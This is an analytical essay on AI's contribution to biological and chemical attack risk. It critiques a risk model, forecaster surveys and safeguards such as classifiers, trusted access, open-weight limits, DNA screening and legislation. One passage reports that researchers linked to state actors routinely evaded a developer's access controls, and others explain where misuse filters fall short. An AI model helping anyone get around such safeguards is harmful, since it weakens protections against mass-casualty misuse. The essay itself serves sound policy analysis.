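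A further difference arises because the median of a total can be higher than the sum of the medians. Suppose two numbers are each equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100. Their medians add up to 20, but the median of their total is 101, because there is a better than even chance that at least one of them is 100. Righetti's median chances of an attack are 0.35% for PhDs, 0.1% for graduates and 0.05% for others. These add up to 0.5%, but the published median for all three groups together is 1%. The table's close match for epidemics is partly luck, because its inputs mix averages and medians and the errors happen to offset each other.

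The headline figures of 2,000 and 14,000 deaths a year are medians, although "expected deaths" normally means an average. If the results are as lopsided as most of the inputs, the averages would be about four times as high, or roughly 8,000 and 58,000 deaths a year. A government weighing the cost of a precaution would usually want the average, even though it depends heavily on rare, enormous epidemics that nobody can estimate well.

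### How little anyone knows about motive

The yearly chance of an epidemic depends most on the share of people who try to cause one, and there is very little data on that share. Righetti's 90% interval for the share of PhDs who try runs from 0.03 to 3 per million, a factor of 100, while the interval for the number of PhDs spans a factor of ten.

Righetti estimated the figure in several ways. Past cases suggested about 0.01 per million for people with science or engineering degrees, because roughly two people in 30 years might plausibly have switched to an epidemic weapon if they could have made one. Even allowing only for chance, two cases are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about an eighth of that to almost four times as much. A comparison with plots against American presidents suggested 0.1 per million. Counting people with apocalyptic beliefs and the few who act on them violently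 gave a lower limit that could be as little as 0.00002 per million. Some forecasters in a survey went as high as 100 per million, which Righetti thought unreasonable. The highest figure is five million times the lowest.

The rate at which PhDs attempt attacks matters most in the version without AI. Righetti set it at ten times the graduates' rate, largely as a judgement, because biologists are more aware that such attacks are possible and more likely to succeed. If the two rates were equal, the chance of an epidemic without AI help would fall from 0.16% to about 0.05%, while the chance with AI help would fall only from 1.13% to 0.92%. AI would then multiply the risk by 17 instead of seven, even though both risks would be slightly lower.

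The assumption that AI doubles the number of people who try is just as important. Without it, the yearly chance would rise to about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. So nearly half of the modeled increase from AI comes from a guess about motive that no laboratory trial could confirm. The two effects also combine strongly in Righetti's own tests. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

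The record allows a rough check of these rates. If they hold for everyone in each group, including the great majority who would fail, they imply between two and three serious attempts a year worldwide. Righetti found 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents of any kind between 1993 and 2024, or about one every two and a half years. Either most attempts never become public or the rates are too high, especially for the 200 million people without relevant degrees.

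Many attempts may stay hidden, because police don't have to report plots they stop early and people who give up may never come to anyone's attention. For one toxin, public records show about eight incidents in the United States this century, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year probably intend to use it. Intelligence agencies may know which figure is closer to the truth, so they could improve this estimate more than any academic could.

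Even a perfect count of past attempts might not predict future ones, because violence comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Mexican cartels carried out five drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Drones are cheap and easy to aim, so they probably suit criminals far better than a disease would, but their spread shows how quickly a rare method can become common.

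### A survey of forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters about similar risks in 2025. The median specialist put the chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. That is a fivefold increase, compared with sevenfold in Righetti's model and sixfold among the 11 reviewers.

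The agreement offers limited reassurance because the two sets of estimates aren't directly comparable. The survey covered epidemics caused by anyone, so its figures should be higher than Righetti's, which count only attacks by small groups. The survey's condition was also much easier to meet, because it required only a good score on a written test, not success in a laboratory.

The estimates are also not independent. Righetti used the survey's answers as evidence for several of the model's inputs. Five superforecasters reviewed the model, and the institute had recommended them because they had done well in the survey. If the forecasters shared a mistaken belief about how many people want to cause an epidemic, it could have affected all three sets of numbers.

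### The case against putting numbers on it

Forecasts of this kind have a poor record. In 2005, a survey for the American senator Richard Lugar found that experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at about 50%. No attack on the scale most people feared followed, but insurgents in Iraq used crude chemical bombs in 2007, so the forecast's accuracy depends on what counts as such an attack. Righetti acknowledges that experts using similar models of nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions.

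Carpenter and colleagues' more basic objection is that a model can assign probabilities only to events somebody has thought of, and they argue that analysts have not anticipated many of the harms advanced AI could cause. They also warn of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. Righetti's model covers only one kind of attack by one kind of attacker and leaves out larger groups, states and chemical weapons, so a low result would not mean the total risk was low.

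Precise figures can also make estimates look better supported than they are. A reader who sees 0.15% become 1.0% may remember that AI makes an epidemic seven times as likely and forget that both numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten. Kempkey and colleagues avoid this by stating their estimates in words. In a study of whether small wars make catastrophic terrorism worse, they multiply the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity of an attack, much as Righetti does. They judge that AI help with planning is "likely or probable" to raise the first two, and that an increase in severity is a "realistic possibility", which means a little under 50% on the British intelligence scale they use.

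But verbal assessments have the opposite weakness. Kempkey and colleagues say their terms express confidence about the direction of a change, not its size. "Likely to increase" could mean a rise of 5% or 500%, and a government deciding how much to spend on a precaution needs to know which. Righetti's numbers are rough, but readers can see from them that nearly half the predicted increase depends on a guess about motive. A verbal assessment could easily have relied on the same guess without anyone noticing.

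The numbers are more useful for comparing assumptions than for forecasting. They support the claim that novices would matter far more if AI really taught them to do the work, because that result holds even when the inputs change a lot. They don't show whether the yearly chance of an epidemic is nearer 0.1% or 1%.

### Predictions that events could refute

A yearly chance of around 1% is very hard to test. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (15 October 2026), by Stephen Casper and co-authors, instead makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may happen. It also describes two hypothetical scenarios. The paper concentrates on mistakes by AI developers, companies that distribute models, and governments.

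A single attack could test several of these predictions at once, but it would provide little evidence about whether Righetti's percentages were right. That test would require investigators to find out how the attackers got access to a model and which decisions had made that possible, and companies to release the records. The predictions would still be little help in estimating how many people want to carry out such an attack. If the first major case were a cyberattack, as the misuse recorded so far suggests it might be, it could confirm most of the predictions without showing that AI had made biological or chemical weapons any easier to build.

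## What limiting access can and cannot do

Nobody knows how many people would attempt a mass-casualty attack if it became easier, and governments can't quickly change how many want to. They have more control over the means of attack. AI companies can restrict what their models help with, suppliers can check who is buying DNA and equipment, and health services can prepare to contain an outbreak. Each measure hinders some attackers much more than others, and most of these measures also interfere with legitimate work.

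### Refusals and filters

The simplest safeguard is refusal training. A developer shows the model many examples of dangerous requests paired with refusals until it declines similar requests. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model, but it isn't reliable enough on its own, so some companies also use filters.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers that check users' requests to Claude Fable 5, and the model's answers, for dangerous biology. Anthropic trains these classifiers on a written set of rules. When a classifier detects dangerous biology, the system passes the request to Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic calls this a fallback. The user usually still gets an answer, so the fallback withholds the extra help Fable could have given a would-be attacker, with some loss of quality for honest users.

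Filters probably work best against people with little training, because harmful and legitimate requests look most alike in advanced research. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen they want to protect against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. A filter strict enough to stop every dangerous expert would also block a lot of medical research.

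### Loosening the filter in August 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in early summer 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. Its tests suggested that the model could give a malicious user "significant uplift", and it had not yet built a filter that could reliably tell dangerous questions from harmless ones. It accepted that the block would frustrate people with biology questions rather than hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it worked on a filter. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes sessions that stopped mid-task.

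In early August the company introduced a narrower filter. It had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the new filter sent about 85% fewer biology-related requests from Fable to Opus. Students and doctors gained most, as did patients trying to understand a lab result. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to Opus, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

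A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the 85% fall more narrowly, as a fall in how often benign questions about elementary biology and medicine trigger the safeguards. Neither version shows how many dangerous requests now get through. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, so it may miss some requests.

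Filters raise many false alarms for each dangerous question they catch because dangerous questions are rare. If an AI service received a million biology questions a day, ten of them from people planning an attack, a filter that caught nine of the ten and wrongly blocked 2% of the rest would stop about 20,000 harmless questions. Cutting the false alarms by 85% would leave 3,000, still more than 300 for every dangerous question caught.

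The August change suggests that a company can sometimes make a filter much less disruptive by defining more carefully what it blocks. This is easiest for questions about blood tests and homework, which were never close to dangerous. The change helped virologists little, and more careful rules may not help them much either, because the same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon.

### Checking the user as well as the question

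If a question doesn't reveal what the answer is for, the company can look at who is asking, which is the purpose of trusted access. Vetted life scientists can use Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, with safeguards designed for professional research. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by September 2026. Only a set of American organisations then had access to Mythos 5.1, though the company said it wanted to add international partners.

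OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a similar arrangement for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers an institution's governance and its biosafety and security controls before granting access. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

Trusted access helps the scientists it admits but leaves everyone else restricted, including independent researchers, small universities and most laboratories outside the United States. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world. A biologist in Kenya could get one and still have to use a weaker model for research questions than a vetted competitor in Boston used.

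Vetting is a serious obstacle for an untrained loner with no institution, but it would do much less against an insider. Bruce Ivins worked in a government biodefence laboratory, so a check on his employer would have found nothing wrong. Vetting also depends on the institution being honest. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that researchers linked to "state actors of concern" were routinely evading its access controls. Anthropic argued that it needed information about accounts and institutions, and some retained data, to verify users and detect misuse.

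Keeping records of how customers use a model can put trade secrets and patients' privacy at risk. Anthropic originally required 30 days of records for all use of Fable 5. It then let eligible business customers use Fable 5.1 without retention until it could offer a system in which customers store the records themselves and normally carry out any human review. That system protects trade secrets and patients' privacy, but it makes oversight depend more on Anthropic having chosen trustworthy customers.

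Governments can also restrict access to a hosted model. ERP Today's *life sciences AI* reports that the Trump administration lifted an export ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after several weeks. The administration imposed the ban over cybersecurity, not biology, but the ban shows that an official decision can quickly affect a hosted model's foreign users, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

All of these controls depend on the model's files staying secret. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy and admitted that it might be unable to provide the strongest protections without help from other companies and governments. It cited a RAND report that called security against top-priority operations by the most capable states "currently not possible". A small group is unlikely to steal a frontier model, but it could use one that someone else stole and published.

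### A pause on new releases

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced a broader restriction. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company had found that the classifiers did not yet meet the standard it thinks more capable models require. In the same essay, Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model.

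In January Amodei had described Anthropic's biology classifiers as highly robust. The November statement doesn't necessarily contradict that, since the company also uses classifiers against hacking and he did not say which ones had fallen short. But a filter that is adequate for one model may not be for a more capable one, because each harmful request it misses gets more useful help.

Pausing training delays the new model for everyone who wanted it, including people with no interest in biology. It also does little to stop an attacker if competitors carry on. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. An attacker who can't use Anthropic's next model may soon have a comparable one from another company.

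Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei hopes that other companies will follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls this a "Race to the Top", in which competition for staff and customers pushes companies to copy one another's good practices.

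### Open-weight models set a time limit

None of these controls works on an open-weight model. If open-weight models eventually match the capabilities of today's restricted models, the restrictions only delay access to those capabilities.

The delay appears to be short. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on general benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reported a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. The estimates differ partly because a model can do well on general tests and still be weaker in a specialised field.

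Neither figure measures the lag in biology. If that lag were also three months, an open-weight model would have matched Fable 5 in biology by about September 2026, or around January 2027 if it were seven. Anthropic initially blocked nearly all biology on Fable 5 because it feared significant uplift. On general benchmarks, December's best open-weight model was already about level with the best public models of early September, which were newer than Fable 5.

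These estimates could be too pessimistic. Companies often have stronger models that they haven't released, so a capability may exist for longer than the measured lag before it reaches the public. Developers of open-weight models can also try to leave out dangerous abilities.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested that idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text about biological threats from models' training data. The resulting models knew less about the subject and lost little general ability. They also resisted later training on the subject better than models with other safeguards did. This is one of the few safeguards that can still work after a model is published. But it also takes useful knowledge away from honest biologists, and it works only if developers choose to use it.

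Similar limits could apply to biological design tools. Bettelheim and Owens report that researchers at Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford and other universities have warned about training AI on data that links a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. Restricting that data would mainly affect skilled attackers, since they are the most able to use the tools. It would also make some virologists' work harder.

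### What a few months are worth

A delay reduces risk even if nobody uses the time well. In Righetti's model, successful AI help raises the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a small group from 0.15% to 1.0%. Delaying that help by six months would give a one-time reduction in risk of about 0.4 percentage points, or roughly 10,000 expected deaths if an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average. If the model's very uncertain numbers are roughly right, that would justify a lot of inconvenience.

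Delaying access helps more if defences are improving in the meantime. Suppose a country will finish a new screening and detection system in 18 months, and a dangerous capability would otherwise become freely available in 12. If access were restricted for six more months, the system would be ready by the time the capability became freely available.

In cybersecurity, defenders can often use a head start quickly. Anthropic gave people who protect important software access to its first Mythos model before anyone else, so that they could find and fix flaws. Biology has no equivalent of a software update that reaches millions of people overnight. Even with early access to a model, researchers need months or years to develop, test, make and distribute a vaccine.

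Better evidence also takes time. Active Site ran its trial with novices in the summer of 2025 and published the results about six months later, which is twice as long as open-weight models take to catch up on general benchmarks. Anthropic complained in February that, by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. So governments and companies have to start most of their work on defences while the evidence of a model's danger is still ambiguous.

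### The case for open weights

Open-weight models have large benefits, many of which trusted access takes away. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company. A university can adapt one cheaply, and a scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve can use one without permission. Researchers can study how the model works and check its developer's safety claims.

A political argument against limiting access to the best models is that it lets a few companies and one or two governments decide who may use them for research. The export ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave scientists abroad a practical reason to want a model that nobody could switch off.

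Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that critics should measure marginal risk, the extra risk an open model creates beyond what people could already do with closed models or a web search. They found that existing research was too weak to estimate it for most kinds of misuse. That finding is two years old, but the Active Site trial gives their argument some support, since even closed models with safety classifiers off gave novices no significant advantage in completing the core laboratory tasks.

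The main weakness in the case for publishing model weights is that publication can't be undone. A company that finds its hosted model is more dangerous than it thought can tighten the filter the same day, but it can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A reasonable compromise would be to publish most models and hold back only those that might, as far as their developers can tell, give serious help with weapons, although developers find this very hard to judge in practice.

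An American ban on publishing open-weight models would achieve little by itself. Raschka found that the leading open-weight model was Chinese and that the best American one was about six months behind. If every American company stopped publishing now, the gap between closed and open models would still be three months. Only an agreement that included China could widen it much. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety, and notes that the White House has taken steps toward a hotline between the two countries for reporting incidents.

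### Screening DNA orders

Controls on materials apply regardless of which AI model, if any, an attacker used. The best known of these controls is synthesis screening. A company that makes custom DNA compares each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms, and checks that the customer is who they claim to be and has a good reason for ordering it.

For most scientists, screening DNA orders means some paperwork and an occasional delay. The burden is greater for researchers who work on dangerous diseases and for small suppliers, which have to pay for software and for staff who can judge unclear cases. Screening mainly hinders people without a credible institution behind them. An insider at a respected laboratory would pass many of the customer checks, and a state could make its own DNA. Screening also does nothing to prevent chemical attacks.

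According to the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, existing US federal frameworks improve screening for federally funded research but don't bind all private suppliers. Companies that screen carefully therefore bear costs that careless competitors avoid, and an attacker needs to find only one careless supplier. In the MIT test, 36 of 38 suppliers filled the order, which suggests that this is a real problem.

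In 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make screening compulsory. In their June letter, the heads of the AI companies asked Congress to require both screening and record-keeping, which would help investigators trace an order after an attack. The Belfer Center also wants suppliers to report customers who fail a legitimacy check. Without a duty to report, a company can refuse a suspicious order without telling the authorities.

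### Equipment and outside laboratories

The Belfer Center proposes a federal licence for sensitive laboratory equipment. Buyers would have to prove who they are and get approval before buying, and the government would keep a register of owners and track later sales.

Licensing equipment could hinder a small group setting up in secret, but it would be expensive to run and a nuisance to comply with. Requiring licences for common machines would burden schools, start-ups and thousands of harmless laboratories, but limiting them to rare machines might miss what a small group would use. Licensing would also have little effect on insiders at established institutions, which already own much of this equipment.

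Controls like these may also be getting harder to enforce. Anthropic argues that cheaper DNA synthesis, standard kits and easy access to common equipment are making materials less of an obstacle. Governments therefore have reason to strengthen existing checks without relying on them alone.

Contract laboratories could screen their customers, as DNA suppliers do. Their services will matter more if AI lets people without hands-on laboratory skills design experiments and hire others to run them. Screening would mean little extra work for legitimate clients, since most already explain what they want done and why.

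### Catching an outbreak early

If prevention fails, health services can still reduce deaths, especially if they detect the outbreak early, because epidemics grow exponentially. If cases double every four days, an outbreak grows about 11-fold in two weeks, so authorities who detect it two weeks earlier have far fewer people to trace and isolate.

The Belfer Center considers American detection too reactive because health authorities often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread. It recommends more monitoring of wastewater and air, including in rural areas, and wider use of metagenomic sequencing. This technique reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a pathogen that tests for specific diseases would miss.

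It also recommends that the government secure capacity to make mRNA vaccines before an emergency. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months from publication of the virus's genome to approval for public use, which was a record. Factories ready in advance could shorten that time, though regulators would still need evidence that a new vaccine was safe.

These measures cost money and raise some privacy questions, but they don't block anyone's research. They also work against every kind of attacker who might start an epidemic, from a loner to a state, and against natural outbreaks. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls for a layered system of defence and suggests that a fast response may deter attacks. Deterrence is plausible for a government or a group with political aims, which might abandon a weapon that seemed unlikely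 to work, but less plausible for someone who would be satisfied with frightening people or killing a few hundred.

Detection and vaccines can do little about a chemical attack, because victims fall ill within minutes or hours and the agent doesn't spread like an infection. Hospitals can prepare by stocking antidotes and protective clothing and by training staff.

### How much of this is about AI?

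Most of the useful measures may not involve AI. Of the Belfer Center's nine recommendations, three concern safeguards in frontier models and six concern DNA, equipment, detection and vaccines. Nearly all of those six would be worth considering even without chatbots.

In Righetti's model, perfect AI safeguards would bring the yearly chance of an epidemic back from 1.0% to 0.15%, but could not lower it further. A health system that halved the deaths from any epidemic would halve the expected toll whether or not attackers had AI help. It would also save lives in natural pandemics, which the model leaves out.

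Perfect safeguards would remove about 85% of the risk in the AI scenario, a larger reduction than halving deaths would achieve. Real safeguards are far from perfect, but companies can introduce them in weeks, and a handful of companies run most of the leading hosted models. Safeguards can also restrict help with chemical weapons, against which DNA screening and vaccines are useless. Dropping safeguards because they are temporary would be a mistake, but treating them as a replacement for slower work on public health would be a worse one.

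### What companies must do by law

Most limits on dangerous capability in American models are still voluntary. Laws passed in California and New York, and rules adopted by the European Union, require developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. This makes it easier for outsiders to criticise a company's safeguards, but a published policy can still be weak.

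The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is also voluntary. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor might notice that a company's biology filter is inadequate, but the accord gives nobody legal power to stop the model's release. It also doesn't cover the Chinese developer of the leading open-weight model.

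Three proposals in Congress would go further, and none had become law by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how they would do it:

| Proposal | What it would add | Limits |
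|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A federal regulator able to block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Slows the release of harmless models too |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

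Approval before release is the most relevant of these powers for open-weight models, because a regulator can do little once the files are public. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That might make developers more cautious in general, but it isn't clear that they would be liable for an attack that someone deliberately used a model to plan.

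Amodei has proposed legislation that would require testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and create a power to block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. It would be hard to decide when a model had reached those capabilities. Anthropic says its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't easily argue that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. A regulator would face the same ambiguity, and a company's lawyers would argue that the evidence was insufficient.

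### Which measures each view supports

The three views of the threat lead to different priorities. Some of the judgements below are ones their supporters have made themselves, and others follow from their arguments:

| Measure | Cheap expertise is the main danger | Other barriers still protect us | Skilled people gain first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on public models | Essential, and worth requiring by law | Small benefit for the trouble they cause | Useful, but weakest against experts |
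| Trusted access | Keeps untrained loners away from the best models | Mostly a burden on scientists | Worthwhile only with good checks on insiders |
| Limits on open weights | Strong case, since one release could reach millions | Weak case without proof of extra risk | Strongest for advanced design tools |
| Synthesis screening | Replaces some of the protection that ignorance used to give | Strengthens a barrier that already exists | Helps, but less against established institutions |
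| Intelligence and policing | Hard to apply to loners who tell nobody | A priority, including for conventional attacks | A priority, because there are fewer people to watch |
| Detection and vaccines | Needed in case one attempt succeeds | Worth having for natural outbreaks alone | Needed because states and experts can pass most checks |

Bettelheim and Owens cite an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 national security specialists. Of these, 70% thought AI had already made it meaningfully more likely that someone would develop a biological weapon, or would make it so within two to three years. They thought the main danger was that AI would lower the barrier for less-skilled people and states, which is closest to Amodei's view. The biosecurity specialists Transformer interviewed mostly worried more about skilled people, so the two groups might well choose different safeguards.

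People in all three camps can support synthesis screening and better public health. They disagree most about restrictions on models. If Amodei is right, every month of weak filters lets models give dangerous help to people who could not have got it elsewhere. But if the sceptics are right, filters mostly slow down biologists, including some working on the vaccines and tests needed after an attack.
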